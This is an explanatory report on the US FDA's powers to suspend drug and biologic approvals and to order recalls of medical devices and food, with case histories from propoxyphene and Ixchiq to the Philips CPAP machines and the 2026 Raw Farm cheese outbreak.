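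The FDA still held that the drug's benefits outweighed its risks at recommended doses, and in July 2009 it rejected a second Public Citizen petition (Phend, 2009, *FDA Slaps Strong Warning on Darvon, Darvocet*). The agency called for a boxed warning, the most prominent kind on a US drug label, and ordered the manufacturers to study overdose deaths and possible effects on the heart.

Pink Sheet's *Cardiac Risks Of Propoxyphene Raced Out Of Control* describes how the heart study changed FDA officials' view of propoxyphene. Before the study, they had seen too little evidence of heart damage at normal doses. Afterward, they concluded that they could not manage the risk of abnormal heart rhythms. In November 2010 the FDA recommended that patients stop using the drug, and its manufacturer, Xanodyne, agreed to withdraw it.

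The withdrawal came thirty-two years after the first petition. The 1978 refusal may have been right given the evidence at the time, since the heart data that persuaded the FDA came much later. But the original petition was about overdose deaths, and Britain acted on those five years before the United States acted.

The FDA's own position on each drug explains much of the difference in results. By the time Califano acted on phenformin, the Bureau of Drugs was already seeking to withdraw it. Califano had asked whether ordinary proceedings would probably end in withdrawal. The agency's staff did not want to withdraw phenylbutazone or, until 2010, propoxyphene, so during that time a Secretary asking the same question would have found no such proceedings under way. Once the FDA decided against propoxyphene, the manufacturer agreed to withdraw it, so a suspension was unnecessary.

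### Labels, requests and ordinary withdrawals

For decades the FDA had few options between leaving a drug alone and getting it off the market. The National Academies' *Regulatory Authorities for Drug Safety*, a chapter of a 2006 report on the drug safety system, said that the threshold for proving an imminent hazard was high and that the agency relied on firms to withdraw dangerous drugs voluntarily. After approval, the FDA could not force a manufacturer to change a label. It could threaten to withdraw approval, but the threat could "ring hollow" because the company knew that the FDA would not want to take the drug from patients who might have no other good treatment.

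In 2007 Congress gave the FDA powers short of taking a drug off the market. The agency can now order changes to a label or require a Risk Evaluation and Mitigation Strategy (REMS), a set of conditions such as special training for prescribers or limits on where patients may get a drug. Neither works quickly if the company resists. The FDA's *Federal Defendants’ Supplemental Brief* (2026), filed on March 3 in *Louisiana v. FDA*, a lawsuit over the abortion drug mifepristone, sets out the time limits.

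For a label change, the steps are:

1. The FDA notifies the company of new safety information, and the company has 30 days to respond.
2. If they disagree, they hold discussions for up to 30 days.
3. The FDA may then issue an order within 15 days.
4. The company has 15 days to submit the new label, or five days to appeal within the agency.

A company that uses all the time allowed can therefore take 90 days to submit a label, even without an appeal. Califano took almost exactly as long to go from petition to suspension. Changing a REMS can take longer, about ten months, because the company may have 120 days to propose the change and the FDA up to 180 days to act on it. The agency can set a shorter deadline and act sooner, but a company that objects can also take the dispute to the FDA's Drug Safety Oversight Board.

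The judge in the mifepristone case had asked whether the FDA could issue "interim orders" if it found a danger during a safety review. The government answered that no such orders exist apart from the Secretary's power to suspend approval. It added in a footnote that the FDA often acts quickly by less formal means, such as warning the public or asking a company to change a label or withdraw a product.

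On April 1, 2020, the FDA asked every manufacturer of ranitidine, the heartburn drug best known as Zantac, to withdraw it from the US market. The agency had found that NDMA, a probable human carcinogen, could build up in the tablets during storage, especially in warm conditions. The FDA had no power to order a recall of an ordinary drug, but the manufacturers complied, and ranitidine disappeared from American pharmacies.

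Suspending ranitidine would have been awkward under Califano's test, which depends on the harm a drug will do while ordinary proceedings run. A cancer risk that grows over years of use is hard to express as deaths in the next six or twelve months. The FDA's request required no finding of near-term harm. It also went to every manufacturer at once, and other heartburn drugs were easy to find, so nobody had much reason to resist.

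The government's other example was Leqembi, a treatment for Alzheimer's disease. In August 2025 the FDA said it would require new label instructions for earlier brain scans, and it alerted doctors and patients before the label was ready. A public warning can change prescribing within days, but doctors still decide whether to use the drug.

When a company refuses to take a drug off the market, the FDA is left with its ordinary withdrawal process, which can take years. In 2011, the FDA approved Makena, an injection to reduce the risk of premature birth. It used accelerated approval, which lets a drug onto the market on early evidence but requires the company to confirm the benefit later. The confirming trial found no benefit. The FDA's drug center proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the manufacturer fought the proposal, and approval did not end until April 2023.

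Makena stayed on sale throughout its contested withdrawal. The emergency power was of little use because the main case against the drug was that it did not work, and an ineffective drug is rarely an imminent hazard. Congress responded in December 2022 by creating a faster withdrawal procedure for drugs with accelerated approval. *Accelerated Removal* (Gaffney, 2024) reports that the next contested withdrawal, of the cancer drug Pepaxto in February 2024, took nearly two years less than Makena's.

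### Mifepristone and the Secretary's power

The mifepristone lawsuit raises the worry that a Secretary, who is a political appointee, could use the suspension power for political reasons. So far the complaint has been that Secretaries neglect the power.

The FDA approved mifepristone in 2000 for ending early pregnancies and originally required three in-person visits to a doctor. It relaxed the conditions in stages. In January 2023, a new REMS dropped the in-person dispensing requirement, so certified pharmacies could mail the drug. On July 31, 2025, the attorneys general of 22 states asked for a full review of mifepristone or its removal from the market until further safety tests were complete. Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary, and Martin Makary, then the FDA Commissioner, agreed in September to review the REMS, according to the *Memorandum Ruling* (2026) of the U.S. District Court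 for the Western District of Louisiana. Louisiana sued in October, arguing that the 2023 change undermined its near-total ban on abortion.

The district court put the case on hold in April 2026 while the FDA completes its review. The FDA's *Federal Defendants’ Status Report* (2026) gives March 2027 as the latest expected date for a report on the main study. A federal appeals court blocked the 2023 rules on May 1, but the Supreme Court put that order on hold on May 14, so pharmacies may still mail the drug while the appeal continues (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Louisiana v. U.S. Food & Drug Administration*).

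In its brief, the government made clear that Kennedy alone could immediately stop sales of an approved drug without going to court. Live Action, an anti-abortion group, highlighted this. Others were already worried about Kennedy's role. BioCentury's *Kennedy expands role in FDA decision-making* (2025) described the administration as extending political influence over FDA decisions from vaccines to abortion drugs. Kennedy has since said that President Trump will make the final decision on mifepristone policy, according to the Pink Sheet's *HHS Secretary Kennedy Says Trump Will Make Final Decision On Mifepristone Policy*.

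Congress barred the Secretary from delegating the decision, so the public knows who is responsible for it, and a junior official cannot remove a drug on a hunch. But the rule also gives the decision to someone who may have no medical training and whose job depends on the president. People who believe that mifepristone is dangerous may see Kennedy's inaction as neglect, and those who believe it is safe may fear that he will act regardless of the evidence.

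The main legal protection is that a Secretary must find an imminent hazard and be able to defend the finding in court. Califano had a unanimous expert panel, a bureau already seeking withdrawal and an estimate of monthly deaths. A Secretary without comparable support would risk losing under the "arbitrary and capricious" test, although a court might take weeks or months to rule and sales could stop in the meantime. Under federal regulations, a suspension also requires the FDA to propose permanent withdrawal, so its staff might have to defend a decision they had advised against.

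### When the FDA can suspend a license itself

The FDA can suspend the license of a biologic, such as a vaccine or gene therapy, without action by the Secretary. The agency's own regulation, 21 CFR 601.6, allows this and sets a lower threshold than the imminent-hazard power does.

| | Drug approval | Biologics license |
|---|---|---|
| Who may suspend it | The Secretary or acting Secretary only | The Commissioner, who has delegated the power to the director of the FDA's biologics center |
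| Finding | An imminent hazard to the public health | Reasonable grounds to believe that a ground for revoking the license exists and creates a danger to health |
| Hearing | Expedited, after the suspension | Not provided for directly in the suspension rule, though the related rule on revocation refers to hearings |

The biologics center came close to a confrontation with Sarepta Therapeutics in July 2025 over Elevidys, the company's gene therapy for Duchenne muscular dystrophy, a disease that gradually destroys boys' muscles. Two teenagers who could no longer walk had died of liver failure after receiving it, and in June Sarepta had stopped shipping it for such patients. A participant in a trial of a related Sarepta therapy for a different muscle disease also died. On July 18 the FDA asked Sarepta to stop all shipments of Elevidys. The company refused the same day, saying its data showed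 no new danger for patients who could still walk, and the FDA announced the refusal.

Sarepta relented on July 21 and agreed to pause all shipments from the end of the next day. On July 28 the FDA recommended that shipments resume for patients who could walk, after investigating the death of an eight-year-old boy in Brazil and finding that Elevidys was not the cause. In November the agency approved a boxed warning about liver failure and limited the therapy to patients aged four and older who could walk.

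Sarepta's reversal counts as voluntary, but the FDA could have suspended the license if the company had kept refusing. Sarepta also faced bad publicity and needed the agency's goodwill for its other therapies, so it is hard to tell how much the legal power influenced its decision.

A month later the FDA did use the power, suspending the license for Ixchiq, a vaccine against chikungunya. This mosquito-borne virus causes fever and severe joint pain, and the vaccine contained a live but weakened form of it. The FDA had licensed Ixchiq in 2023 and, on May 9, 2025, recommended pausing its use in people aged 60 and older while officials investigated serious illnesses, according to CIDRAP's *FDA suspends license for chikungunya vaccine Ixchiq over serious safety concerns*. On August 6 the agency lifted the pause and approved a label with new safety information.

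That decision drew on reports received up to July 16. On August 15 the biologics center learned of four more serious cases. One was a 55-year-old man with symptoms of a possible brain infection or disorder, whose only known medical condition was high blood pressure. The manufacturer, Valneva, had not offered to stop distribution by August 21. The center suspended the license at 1:35 p.m. the next day, told the company by telephone, and confirmed the decision in a letter from the FDA (2025).

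The letter lists 32 reports of serious illness, 25 of them from abroad, with 21 hospitalizations and three deaths. Twenty-six of the illnesses resembled chikungunya. Laboratory tests found the vaccine's own strain of the virus in connection with one death and four serious illnesses, which is much stronger evidence of cause than timing alone. The case of the 55-year-old also suggested that the danger was not confined to old or frail people, so an age limit might not have been enough.

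The letter does not estimate how many vaccinated people became seriously ill. Without that number, nobody can compare Ixchiq with phenformin or weigh the vaccine's danger against that of the disease it prevents. The case for an emergency also rested on only four new reports since the center approved the August 6 label. But a second chikungunya vaccine was on the market, so a suspension did not leave people without protection.

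The suspension immediately made further shipments illegal, with possible criminal penalties. Valneva had to notify every distributor that had received the vaccine in the previous 60 days. The center would also propose permanent withdrawal unless the company asked within ten working days to put the matter on hold. Ixchiq had accelerated approval, so the faster procedure that Congress created after Makena applied.

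The suspension came seven days after the center learned of the new cases, whereas the phenformin order came 94 days after the petition. The center's director could act on his own authority, his staff held the data, and he did not have to show that the danger was imminent. Morgan Lewis expected companies to challenge such suspensions in court, particularly if the FDA shortened or denied a hearing. It also expected the threat of suspension to strengthen the agency's position in negotiations.

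Giving the power to a lower official did not keep politics out of it. Vinay Prasad, who signed the Ixchiq letter, had left the FDA at the end of July amid anger over the agency's handling of Elevidys, and returned in August. According to AgencyIQ's *Policy and promises*, he had to leave twice over controversial decisions. The Commissioner's office, which delegated the power to Prasad's post, has also been unstable. Bascom and Cooper (2026) reported in *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* that Makary resigned in May 2026, that his acting successor, Kyle Diamantas, submitted a resignation effective December 4, and that the department chose Sara Brenner as the next acting Commissioner.

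## Ordering the recall of a medical device

An order to recall a medical device, like the suspension of a vaccine license, doesn't need the health secretary's signature. Section 518(e) of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act gives the FDA the power to order device recalls, and in the 1990s the agency delegated it to the directors and deputy directors of its product centers and their compliance offices.

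### Why Congress added the power in 1990

In 1976 Congress had already given the FDA some powers over dangerous devices in section 518. Subsection (a) let the agency order a company to notify users of a risk, and subsection (b) let it order the company to repair a device, replace it or refund its price. For either order, the FDA had to find that the device posed an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health.

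To order a repair, the FDA also had to show that the device "did not meet the state-of-the-art" when the company designed and made it, according to a 1990 House committee report. A manufacturer could therefore defend a dangerous device by arguing that nobody knew how to build a better one at the time. A Senate committee found that the agency had never used the repair power in fourteen years and blamed the "intricate findings and procedures". The FDA quoted both committees when it published its final recall rule in the Federal Register (1996).

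Congress responded with the Safe Medical Devices Act of 1990, which added subsection (e) and left the repair power in place. The new test depends on how dangerous the device is, regardless of the maker's skill or fault.

The recall power took effect before the FDA had written regulations for it. The FDA issued all four of its recall orders before it proposed a rule in *Medical Device Recall Authority* (1994). The final rule, part 810 of title 21 of the Code of Federal Regulations, took effect in May 1997. By GAO's count, the last order came in 1992, so the FDA has never ordered a recall under its current procedure.

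### What "more likely than not" demands

To order a recall, the FDA must find a "reasonable probability" that a device would cause serious adverse health consequences or death. The Senate committee took "reasonable probability" to mean more likely than not, and the FDA adopted that definition in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Medical Device Recall Authority* (1996). Serious consequences include injuries that are life-threatening, permanent or long-term, but exclude those that are temporary, reasonably reversible and not life-threatening.

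It is less clear which event has to be more likely than not. If the test applied to each user, a device that killed one patient in ten would fail to qualify. If it applies to everyone who uses the device, much smaller individual risks are enough. Suppose that each of *n* devices has the same independent chance *p* of seriously injuring someone. The chance of at least one serious injury is then 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*, which passes one half when *p* is greater than about 0.69 ÷ *n*. Two of the devices that the FDA ordered off the market show the scale:

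- About 3,325 feeding pumps: a risk of roughly 1 in 4,800 for each pump
- About 28,500 patient lifts: a risk of roughly 1 in 41,000 for each lift

The second reading fits better. The Senate committee wrote of the harm that "continued distribution" of a device would cause, which suggests it meant the total effect of leaving the device on sale. The test for a Class I recall is nearly the same, and the FDA classified 350 device recalls as Class I in fiscal years 2020 to 2024. Few of those devices can have been likely to injure most of their users.

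But the second reading can't be the whole test, because almost any widely used implant will eventually hurt somebody. The FDA also has to rely on its hazard evaluation, in which staff consider the injuries so far, the people exposed, and the severity and likelihood of harm. They also compare the risk of stopping distribution with the risk of letting it continue, including whether other devices are available. This comparison matters because a pacemaker with a rare fault may satisfy the second reading and still be better for patients than no pacemaker.

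Manufacturers worried about how much proof the FDA would need to order a recall. Two commenters on the proposed rule objected that a definition in the future tense would allow recalls on "mere suspicion", and asked for the past tense. The FDA refused because an order is meant to prevent future injuries. It did accept that it needs a firm basis and must give the company its grounds in writing. A laboratory test or a design defect could provide that basis before anyone is hurt, if it shows that serious harm would probably follow.

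### From the finding to the recall order

Before it makes the finding, the FDA informally tells the company its tentative conclusions and gives it a chance to respond. The statute does not require this step, which the agency added to the final rule after companies complained that they would have no hearing before an order. A company can use the consultation to dispute the evidence or start a voluntary recall, and if the recall is adequate, the FDA will probably not make the finding. A device maker can therefore avoid an order under the regulation by acting in time, much as a food company can under its statute.

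If the company does neither, the FDA can issue a cease-distribution order. For a device, the company must also tell health professionals and facilities such as hospitals and nursing homes to stop using it. The FDA can dictate the key information in the company's letter. It can also demand to know how many devices were made, how many are in people's homes, and the names and addresses of everyone in the supply chain who received one. The FDA can send the order to an importer, distributor or retailer as well as to the manufacturer.

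The statute requires the FDA to issue this order once it has made the finding, but the FDA's regulation uses "may". In 1996 the agency maintained that it could decline to issue an order even after the finding. Companies have little reason to contest that reading, because it can only spare them an order.

The company can then ask for an informal hearing or for a written review. The time limits are as follows.

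| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Company asks for a hearing | Set in the order; ordinarily at least 3 working days after receiving it |
| Company asks for a written review instead | Set in the order; usually within 10 working days of its issue |
| FDA holds the hearing | Ordinarily at least 2 working days after the request, and within 10 working days of the order |
| FDA decides whether to keep, change or cancel the order, or require a recall | Within 15 working days of the hearing or the written request |
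| FDA orders a recall if the company asks for neither | Within 15 working days of the first order |
| FDA reviews the company's recall plan | Within 7 working days of receiving it |
| FDA answers a request to end the order | Within 30 working days |

A contested case can therefore take 25 working days, or five weeks, from the first order to the decision on a recall. The FDA can go much faster. Congress wanted it to be able to give notice, hold a hearing and decide in a single day, and the agency may refuse a hearing if the company raises no genuine dispute of fact. The five weeks also matter less because the company is not allowed to ship the device in the meantime.

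Several companies wanted orders to lapse automatically if the FDA missed a deadline. The agency refused, so the device stays off the market if a decision is late. It also declined to set a deadline for issuing the first order, reasoning that the company could keep selling until then. The time limits protect companies from a slow agency, but they don't protect patients, who can keep getting hurt while officials decide whether to issue that order.

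Companies had a better argument about the warning letters. One commenter thought it meaningless to hold a hearing after the company had already told its customers to stop using the product. The FDA answered that Congress had chosen this sequence, and that customers could go back to using the device if the agency canceled the order. But a hospital that has bought a competitor's pump may not switch back, and the company's only real chance to prevent that loss is the consultation before the FDA issues the order.

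At the hearing, the company in effect has to show that its devices are not dangerous. If it fails, the FDA may require a recall. The agency may also require one if the company ignores the first order, or if it obeys and starts a voluntary recall that proves ineffective.

The recall order can extend to wholesalers, retailers or users such as hospitals, and can include a timetable. The company proposes a plan and the FDA can rewrite it. The company must also check that everyone concerned has received the warning, and send the FDA regular status reports. In its *Supporting Statement for Medical Device Recall Authority*, the FDA expected each company to file 6 to 12 such reports a year and to spend up to 40 hours on each. According to GAO, these checks and reports are compulsory only in a mandatory recall.

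Disobeying either order makes the device legally misbranded. The government can then seize it, ask a court for an injunction, or seek civil or criminal penalties against those responsible.

In 1994 the FDA noted that Class I device recalls had averaged 19 a year over the previous five years, and predicted that it would order at most one or two recalls a year. Even that proved too high. It guessed that each order would cost less than $2 million, a figure it took from an old nationwide recall of ten million cans of mushrooms.

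### The four orders

GAO lists the four devices as a wheelchair lift, a ventilating system, a feeding pump and a disinfecting solution.

The wheelchair lift was the Century SAF-Lift, which moved patients in a special chair into and out of a whirlpool bath. FDA's *Enforcement Report* (1992) records a high rate of failure, in which the chair could come loose from the lift while a patient was in the air or being lowered. About 28,500 units were in circulation in the United States and abroad, and the recall covered everything made before March 1990. The manufacturer began telephoning customers on February 12, 1991, eleven weeks after the recall power became law. The entry does not give the date of the FDA's order, so some calls may have come before the order.

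The feeding pump, sold as the Medline/Dynacor Dynafeed, delivered liquid nutrition to patients. FDA's *Enforcement Report* (1991) cites "numerous design defects" that could electrocute a patient or operator, or cause the pump to deliver too much or too little formula. Medline Industries, which was not one of the two listed manufacturers, sent the recall letter on September 9, 1991. The recall covered every serial number, about 3,325 pumps. Because the defects were in the design, the FDA did not have to work out which batches were faulty.

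The disinfecting solution was almost certainly Sporicidin, which hospitals used to sterilize reusable instruments. It had failed the government's effectiveness tests. On December 13, 1991, the FDA went to court to seize five of its maker's products and issued an order against two of them, Sporicidin Cold Sterilizing Solution and Sporicidin-HD. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention's *Federal Regulatory Action Against Sporicidin Cold Sterilizing Solution* describes that order as the first step toward a mandatory recall. The company settled with the FDA in May 1992, according to The Gray Sheet's *Sporicidin/FTC settlement*.

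Sporicidin is the most useful case for understanding the legal standard. When the FDA acted, the CDC knew of no infection linked to the sterilizing solution. The danger was that instruments contaminated with one patient's blood would be used on the next patient, and the evidence came from tests. The recall power also mattered least on its own in this case, because the Environmental Protection Agency ordered the company to stop selling the solution the same day, and the Federal Trade Commission sued over its advertising.

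GAO gives no maker, date or defect for the ventilating system.

Trade-press lists sometimes add a 2008 action against a company called Nebion, but GAO's count includes no device recall order after 1992. If that count is complete, the Nebion action either used a different power or did not go as far as a recall order.

The number of orders may understate the power's effect in its early years. The FDA wrote in 1994 that section 518(e) had already been useful in getting "several devices" off the market promptly. It did not say whether these were only devices under order or also included others whose makers gave in before an order was issued.

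### Philips and the breathing machines

The largest modern test of these powers began on June 14, 2021, when Philips Respironics recalled ventilators and other breathing machines. Many of them were CPAP machines, which blow air through a mask to keep a sleeping person's airway open. The foam that reduced the machines' noise could break down and cause serious, even life-threatening, injury. RecallCheck's *Philips Respironics E30 with Humidifier, Continuous Ventilator, Minimum Ventilatory Support* (2021), a copy of the FDA's record, lists the recall as voluntary and Class I, covering about 15.4 million units, 10.3 million of them in the United States.

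The FDA repeatedly raised concerns with Philips about how it was communicating the recall, and concluded that a significant portion of users probably did not know about the danger. In March 2022, nearly nine months after the recall began, the agency issued a notification order under section 518(a). The FDA found that the foam posed an unreasonable risk of substantial harm to public health, and required Philips to notify patients and others of the recall and the risk. Jeff Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, said the order let the agency "mandate" better communication from the company (RTTNews, *FDA orders Philips Respironics to notify patients suppliers about certain ventilator recalls*).

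Users who knew about the danger still needed safe machines. In May 2022 the FDA proposed a second order, under section 518(b), that would have required Philips to submit a plan to repair, replace or refund machines made after November 2015. For this order, the FDA had to argue that Philips had not properly designed or made the machines by the standards of the time. The same kind of requirement had frustrated Congress in 1990.

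The dispute ended in court instead, in April 2024, when a federal judge approved a consent decree that restricted Philips' production and sale of new breathing machines in the United States until it met the FDA's requirements. The decree also required the company to carry out a plan for the machines it had already recalled. By the time the CPAP machine left the market in 2024, according to GAO, the FDA had received more than 500 reports of deaths associated with it since 2021. These reports do not prove that the foam killed anyone, since people who need help breathing are often seriously ill, but the agency had been dealing with a possible danger on that scale for years.

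In principle, the FDA could have used its power to order a recall. It had classified the recall as Class I, and its 1996 rule had promised to use the power when a voluntary recall was ineffective and the danger remained. By early 2022, the agency was publicly describing something close to that situation.

A recall order would have missed most of the machines, because CPAP users generally keep theirs at home, where a device recall order does not apply. An order could have covered machines in warehouses and shops, and those in hospitals that could replace them immediately. For people at home, it could have required a warning, which the notification order already required.

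The recall power also does not include a right to a replacement or a refund. Those remedies fall under section 518(b), which has a harder test. This was probably the more serious gap for someone with sleep apnea or a failing lung, who could not simply stop using the machine and wait. Stopping new sales would have helped little, because the main danger came from machines that Philips had already sold.

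A recall order would still have given the FDA control over how Philips ran the recall. In a voluntary recall, the agency can recommend changes to the company's plan but cannot impose them. Under an order, the FDA could have rewritten the plan, set a timetable, and required Philips to confirm that its warnings had arrived, with penalties if it did not comply. FDA officials told GAO that turning a voluntary recall into a mandatory one takes a lot of time and staff. The formal steps after the first order, however, can take as little as about five weeks. In the Philips case, even a few months of that work in 2021 might have been worthwhile, since the notification order took nearly nine months and the court settlement almost three years.

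## Ordering the recall of food

The FDA has ordered one food recall, in 2018, against a Las Vegas company that sold kratom. Before ordering a recall, the agency must formally offer the firm a chance to recall the product voluntarily. Three firms are known to have received this offer, and two of them recalled their products within a week.

### Before 2011

Until 2011, the FDA generally had to either rely on a firm to recall unsafe food voluntarily or get a court order, according to its *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2013). Infant formula was the exception. Going to court is slow, and people may eat the food within days.

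Congress added the recall power in the Food Safety Modernization Act (FSMA), which President Obama signed on January 4, 2011. The law followed a number of large outbreaks and recalls (Morgan Lewis, 2013). Foodborne illness accounts for about 48 million cases, 128,000 hospitalizations and 3,000 deaths a year, according to the FDA's report. Most of FSMA aims to prevent contamination, but the recall power, section 423 of the Federal Food, Drug, and Cosmetic Act, is for contaminated food that reaches the market anyway.

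### How section 423 works

The U.S. Code's *Title 21—Food and Drugs* contains the full procedure:

1. The FDA finds that a food meets the legal test for an order, which covers harm to animals as well as people. It may rely on any information, including the reports that food companies must file about dangerous products.
2. It offers the firm an opportunity to stop distribution and recall the food, and may set a deadline.
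3. If the firm refuses or misses the deadline, the FDA may order it to stop distribution immediately and to tell everyone who handles or has received the food to do the same.
4. The FDA offers an informal hearing, to take place within two days of that order. The firm can dispute the order and argue against a recall.
5. If the FDA still thinks removal is necessary, it changes the order to require a recall, with a timetable and progress reports. Otherwise it cancels or modifies the order.
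6. The FDA issues a press release that names the food, describes the risk and, where practicable, tells consumers about similar foods that are not affected.

The FDA must make the offer once it has made the finding, but it only "may" issue the cease-distribution order, so a firm's refusal doesn't oblige the agency to go further.

The hearing comes within two days, sooner than it does for devices. Food spoils, so a firm that won after a long wait might have nothing left to sell. But two days leaves little time for new laboratory tests, so the firm will mostly have to argue from results it already has.

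The rule that only the Commissioner or the Secretary may order a recall does not mention cease-distribution orders, which suggests that a lower official could issue one. But Congress uses the terms inconsistently, and elsewhere in the same provisions it calls cease-distribution orders "recall orders".

The FDA can limit a cease-distribution order to certain regions or markets if that would not endanger the public. For alcoholic drinks, it must first give the Treasury's alcohol and tobacco bureau a chance to act. A firm that disobeys a recall order may have to pay the FDA a fee on top of any other penalty.

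### Offers, stops and recalls

Counts of how often the FDA has used section 423 differ because people count different steps.

| Step | Known uses |
|---|---|
| Formal offer of a voluntary recall, section 423(a) | Kasel (February 2013), USPlabs (November 2013), Triangle Pharmanaturals (2018) |
| Cease-distribution order, section 423(b) | Presumably Triangle Pharmanaturals (2018) |
| Recall order, section 423(d) | Triangle Pharmanaturals (April 2018) |

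Food Poisoning Bulletin's *FDA Publishes Draft Guidance on Mandatory Recall Authority*, written before the Triangle case, counts two uses of the power, although the FDA had not yet ordered any food recall. The agency counted the same way when it called its letter to USPlabs the second time it had exercised its recall authority. The Congressional Research Service reports a single use, counting only the recall order.

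Accounts of the Kasel letter also conflict. Food Safety News' *FDA Flexes Muscles To Achieve Kasel Pet Treat Recall* (2013) calls it a "last chance" letter and gives its formal name as a prehearing order to cease distribution. In its report to Congress, the FDA describes the letter as the offer that comes before any such order.

### Two firms that accepted the offer

Kasel Associates Industries made jerky and other pet treats in Denver, for sale at chains such as Target, Petco and Costco. In 2012, FDA and Colorado inspectors found salmonella in its products. That September, 48 of the 87 environmental samples the FDA took at the factory tested positive, as did every finished treat it tested. The FDA found more than ten types of salmonella, which suggested several sources of contamination. Nobody had reported a human illness, though the agency had received a few complaints about sick dogs.

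That fall Kasel recalled specific lots that had tested positive, but it refused to recall everything it had made between April 20 and September 19. The FDA inspected the factory again on February 13, 2013, and found enough improvement that it saw no need for a seizure or an injunction. But the old treats were still on sale, and most had a shelf life of two years. The agency sent its formal offer that day and gave Kasel two business days to answer. Kasel announced the full recall on February 19.

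An FDA spokesperson attributed the recall to the letter. The sequence of events supports this, because Kasel had resisted a full recall for months and the main evidence against the company was already old. The recall came six days after the letter, but the FDA had taken about five months after the September inspection to send it.

USPlabs, a Dallas company, sold a dietary supplement called OxyElite Pro. In 2013, health officials investigated an outbreak of nonviral hepatitis that began in Hawaii. Of the 97 patients they identified, 72 reported taking an OxyElite Pro product. At least 47 went to the hospital, at least three received liver transplants, and one died.

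On October 11 the FDA warned USPlabs by letter that its products were adulterated because they contained a new ingredient, aegeline, and the company had not given the agency the required evidence of its safety. The agency threatened enforcement if the company did not stop distributing them. On November 6 the FDA sent the formal offer, which added evidence from 46 patients' medical records. Twenty-seven had taken OxyElite Pro before falling ill, and 17 of those were taking no other supplement. USPlabs recalled the products on November 9 and expanded the recall to another flavor ten days later, according to the FDA's *Annual Report to Congress on the Use of Mandatory Recall Authority* (2015).

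This recall is harder to attribute to the offer alone, because the letter contained new evidence of injuries as well as the threat of an order. NutraIngredients-USA's *Following on Hawaii liver injury reports, USPlabs issues national recall* quotes the company's statement, which acknowledged the epidemiological evidence linking its products to serious liver damage.

### Triangle Pharmanaturals and the one recall order

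Kratom is a Southeast Asian plant that some people take as a stimulant or painkiller. In early 2018 the FDA suspected it of causing a national salmonella outbreak. By mid-March the infections had reached 35 states, and 40 of the 55 patients whom investigators asked about kratom had taken it, according to HBW Insight's *Las Vegas Kratom Marketer Rolls Dice On FDA's Mandatory Recall Authority* (2018).

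Oregon health officials collected two samples of Triangle's kratom from a shop, and both contained salmonella. Four more samples associated with the company also contained it, according to the FDA alert *Kratom-containing Products by Triangle Pharmanaturals*. The strains did not match those in the national outbreak. The FDA (2018) announced that Triangle had refused repeated requests for a voluntary recall.

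The agency formally offered Triangle the chance to recall its products voluntarily. On April 2, it ordered the company to recall every food containing powdered kratom that the company had made, processed, packed or held. Section 423 requires a cease-distribution order and an opportunity for a hearing between those two steps, but the FDA's *Fiscal Year 2018 Annual Report to Congress* mentions neither in its account of the case. By April 13, the FDA's 2018 list of recalled products had 26 entries under seven brand names.

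Triangle then agreed to comply but did not start the recall. The FDA told state regulators that the company had not supplied a full product list or its distribution records. CIFOR, a council that helps government agencies coordinate their response to foodborne outbreaks, posted the message on April 20 as *IMPORTANT FDA INFORMATION* (2018). In it, the FDA asked state officials to tell shops to set the products aside. It also asked the officials to use their own legal powers against any shop that refused, and to find out who had supplied the shops.

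More than two weeks after its first food recall order, the FDA was asking the states to help find the product. An order makes refusal illegal, but the agency still needs the firm's records to know where the food went. Firms that refuse to recall food until they are ordered to are also likely to cooperate least afterwards.

Triangle may have had little reason to seek the FDA's goodwill. According to HBW Insight, the agency was also trying to force all kratom products off the market, whether or not they contained salmonella. So a kratom seller that recalled its stock could not expect the agency to accept its next batch.

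### What the annual reports leave out

Congress requires an annual report on section 423 that identifies the foods involved and gives the number of formal offers, firms that did not comply, and orders. The FDA reported no activity for fiscal years 2015, 2016, 2019, 2021, 2022 and 2024. As of April 2026, the Congressional Research Service counted only the 2018 recall order, so the FDA had issued no others by then, including in fiscal 2025. It may have made further offers, which that count doesn't cover.

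The report must also list "public health advisories" that warn people not to eat an adulterated food because it poses an imminent danger. In its first report, the FDA said it was still deciding which announcements qualified. Since its second report, it has counted only announcements made after it sent a letter under section 423, reasoning that Congress imposed the reporting duty in the same section of FSMA that created the recall power.

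This is a weak reading of the law. Congress listed advisories separately from offers and orders, as another reason for a food to appear in the report. Under the FDA's reading, the letter would already put any food with an advisory in the report, so listing advisories separately would add no foods. The FDA's better argument is that it publishes its other warnings on its website, where Congress can find them.

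The reading keeps many dangerous foods out of the reports. On September 20, 2024, ten days before the fiscal year ended, the FDA cautioned pet owners about five raw pet foods from Darwin's Natural Pet Products that had tested positive for salmonella. Yet its report for that fiscal year lists no public health advisories. Bill Marler, a lawyer who represents victims of food poisoning, writes in his blog post *After Listeria, Salmonella and E. coli positive samples* that Darwin's also refused to recall its products, and he asks why the FDA issued no order. The reports also omit such refusals, because they cover only firms that received a formal offer.

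The FDA's reports also leave out informal threats. In *FDA Demonstrates Bias Against Raw Milk in Unfounded Raw Cheese Recall*, the California dairy Raw Farm says the FDA made it choose in February 2024 between recalling its cheese voluntarily and facing a mandatory recall. The company recalled the cheese that month, but the fiscal 2024 report lists no mandatory recall activity. Either the company exaggerated, or the FDA threatened to use its power without sending the letter that would have been counted in the report. If such threats are common, the power has more influence than the reports suggest.

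### Raw Farm in 2026

Two years later, Raw Farm refused a recall, which makes its case the best recent test of how the FDA uses section 423. Most of the dates below come from the FDA's *Outbreak Investigation of E. coli O157:H7* (2026).

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| March 15 | The FDA announces seven infections in three states, names Raw Farm cheddar as the likely source, and says the company has declined to remove it |
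| March 20 | Ten members of Congress urge the FDA to use its mandatory power |
| March 26 | The FDA reports two more infections, making nine |
| March 30 | The FDA says it has asked again and received no response |
| April 2 | Raw Farm recalls cheddar "under protest" |
| April 7 | Raw Farm withdraws the words "under protest" but still disputes that it caused the outbreak |
| April 30 | The outbreak is declared over |

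Three patients went to the hospital. One developed hemolytic uremic syndrome, a complication that can cause kidney failure. More than half of the patients were children under five.

#### How strong was the evidence?

The evidence against the company came mainly from interviews. All eight patients whom officials interviewed had consumed raw dairy products, which few Americans do. The seven who knew the brand all named Raw Farm. Genetic sequencing showed that the patients' bacteria were closely related, so the infections probably had a common source.

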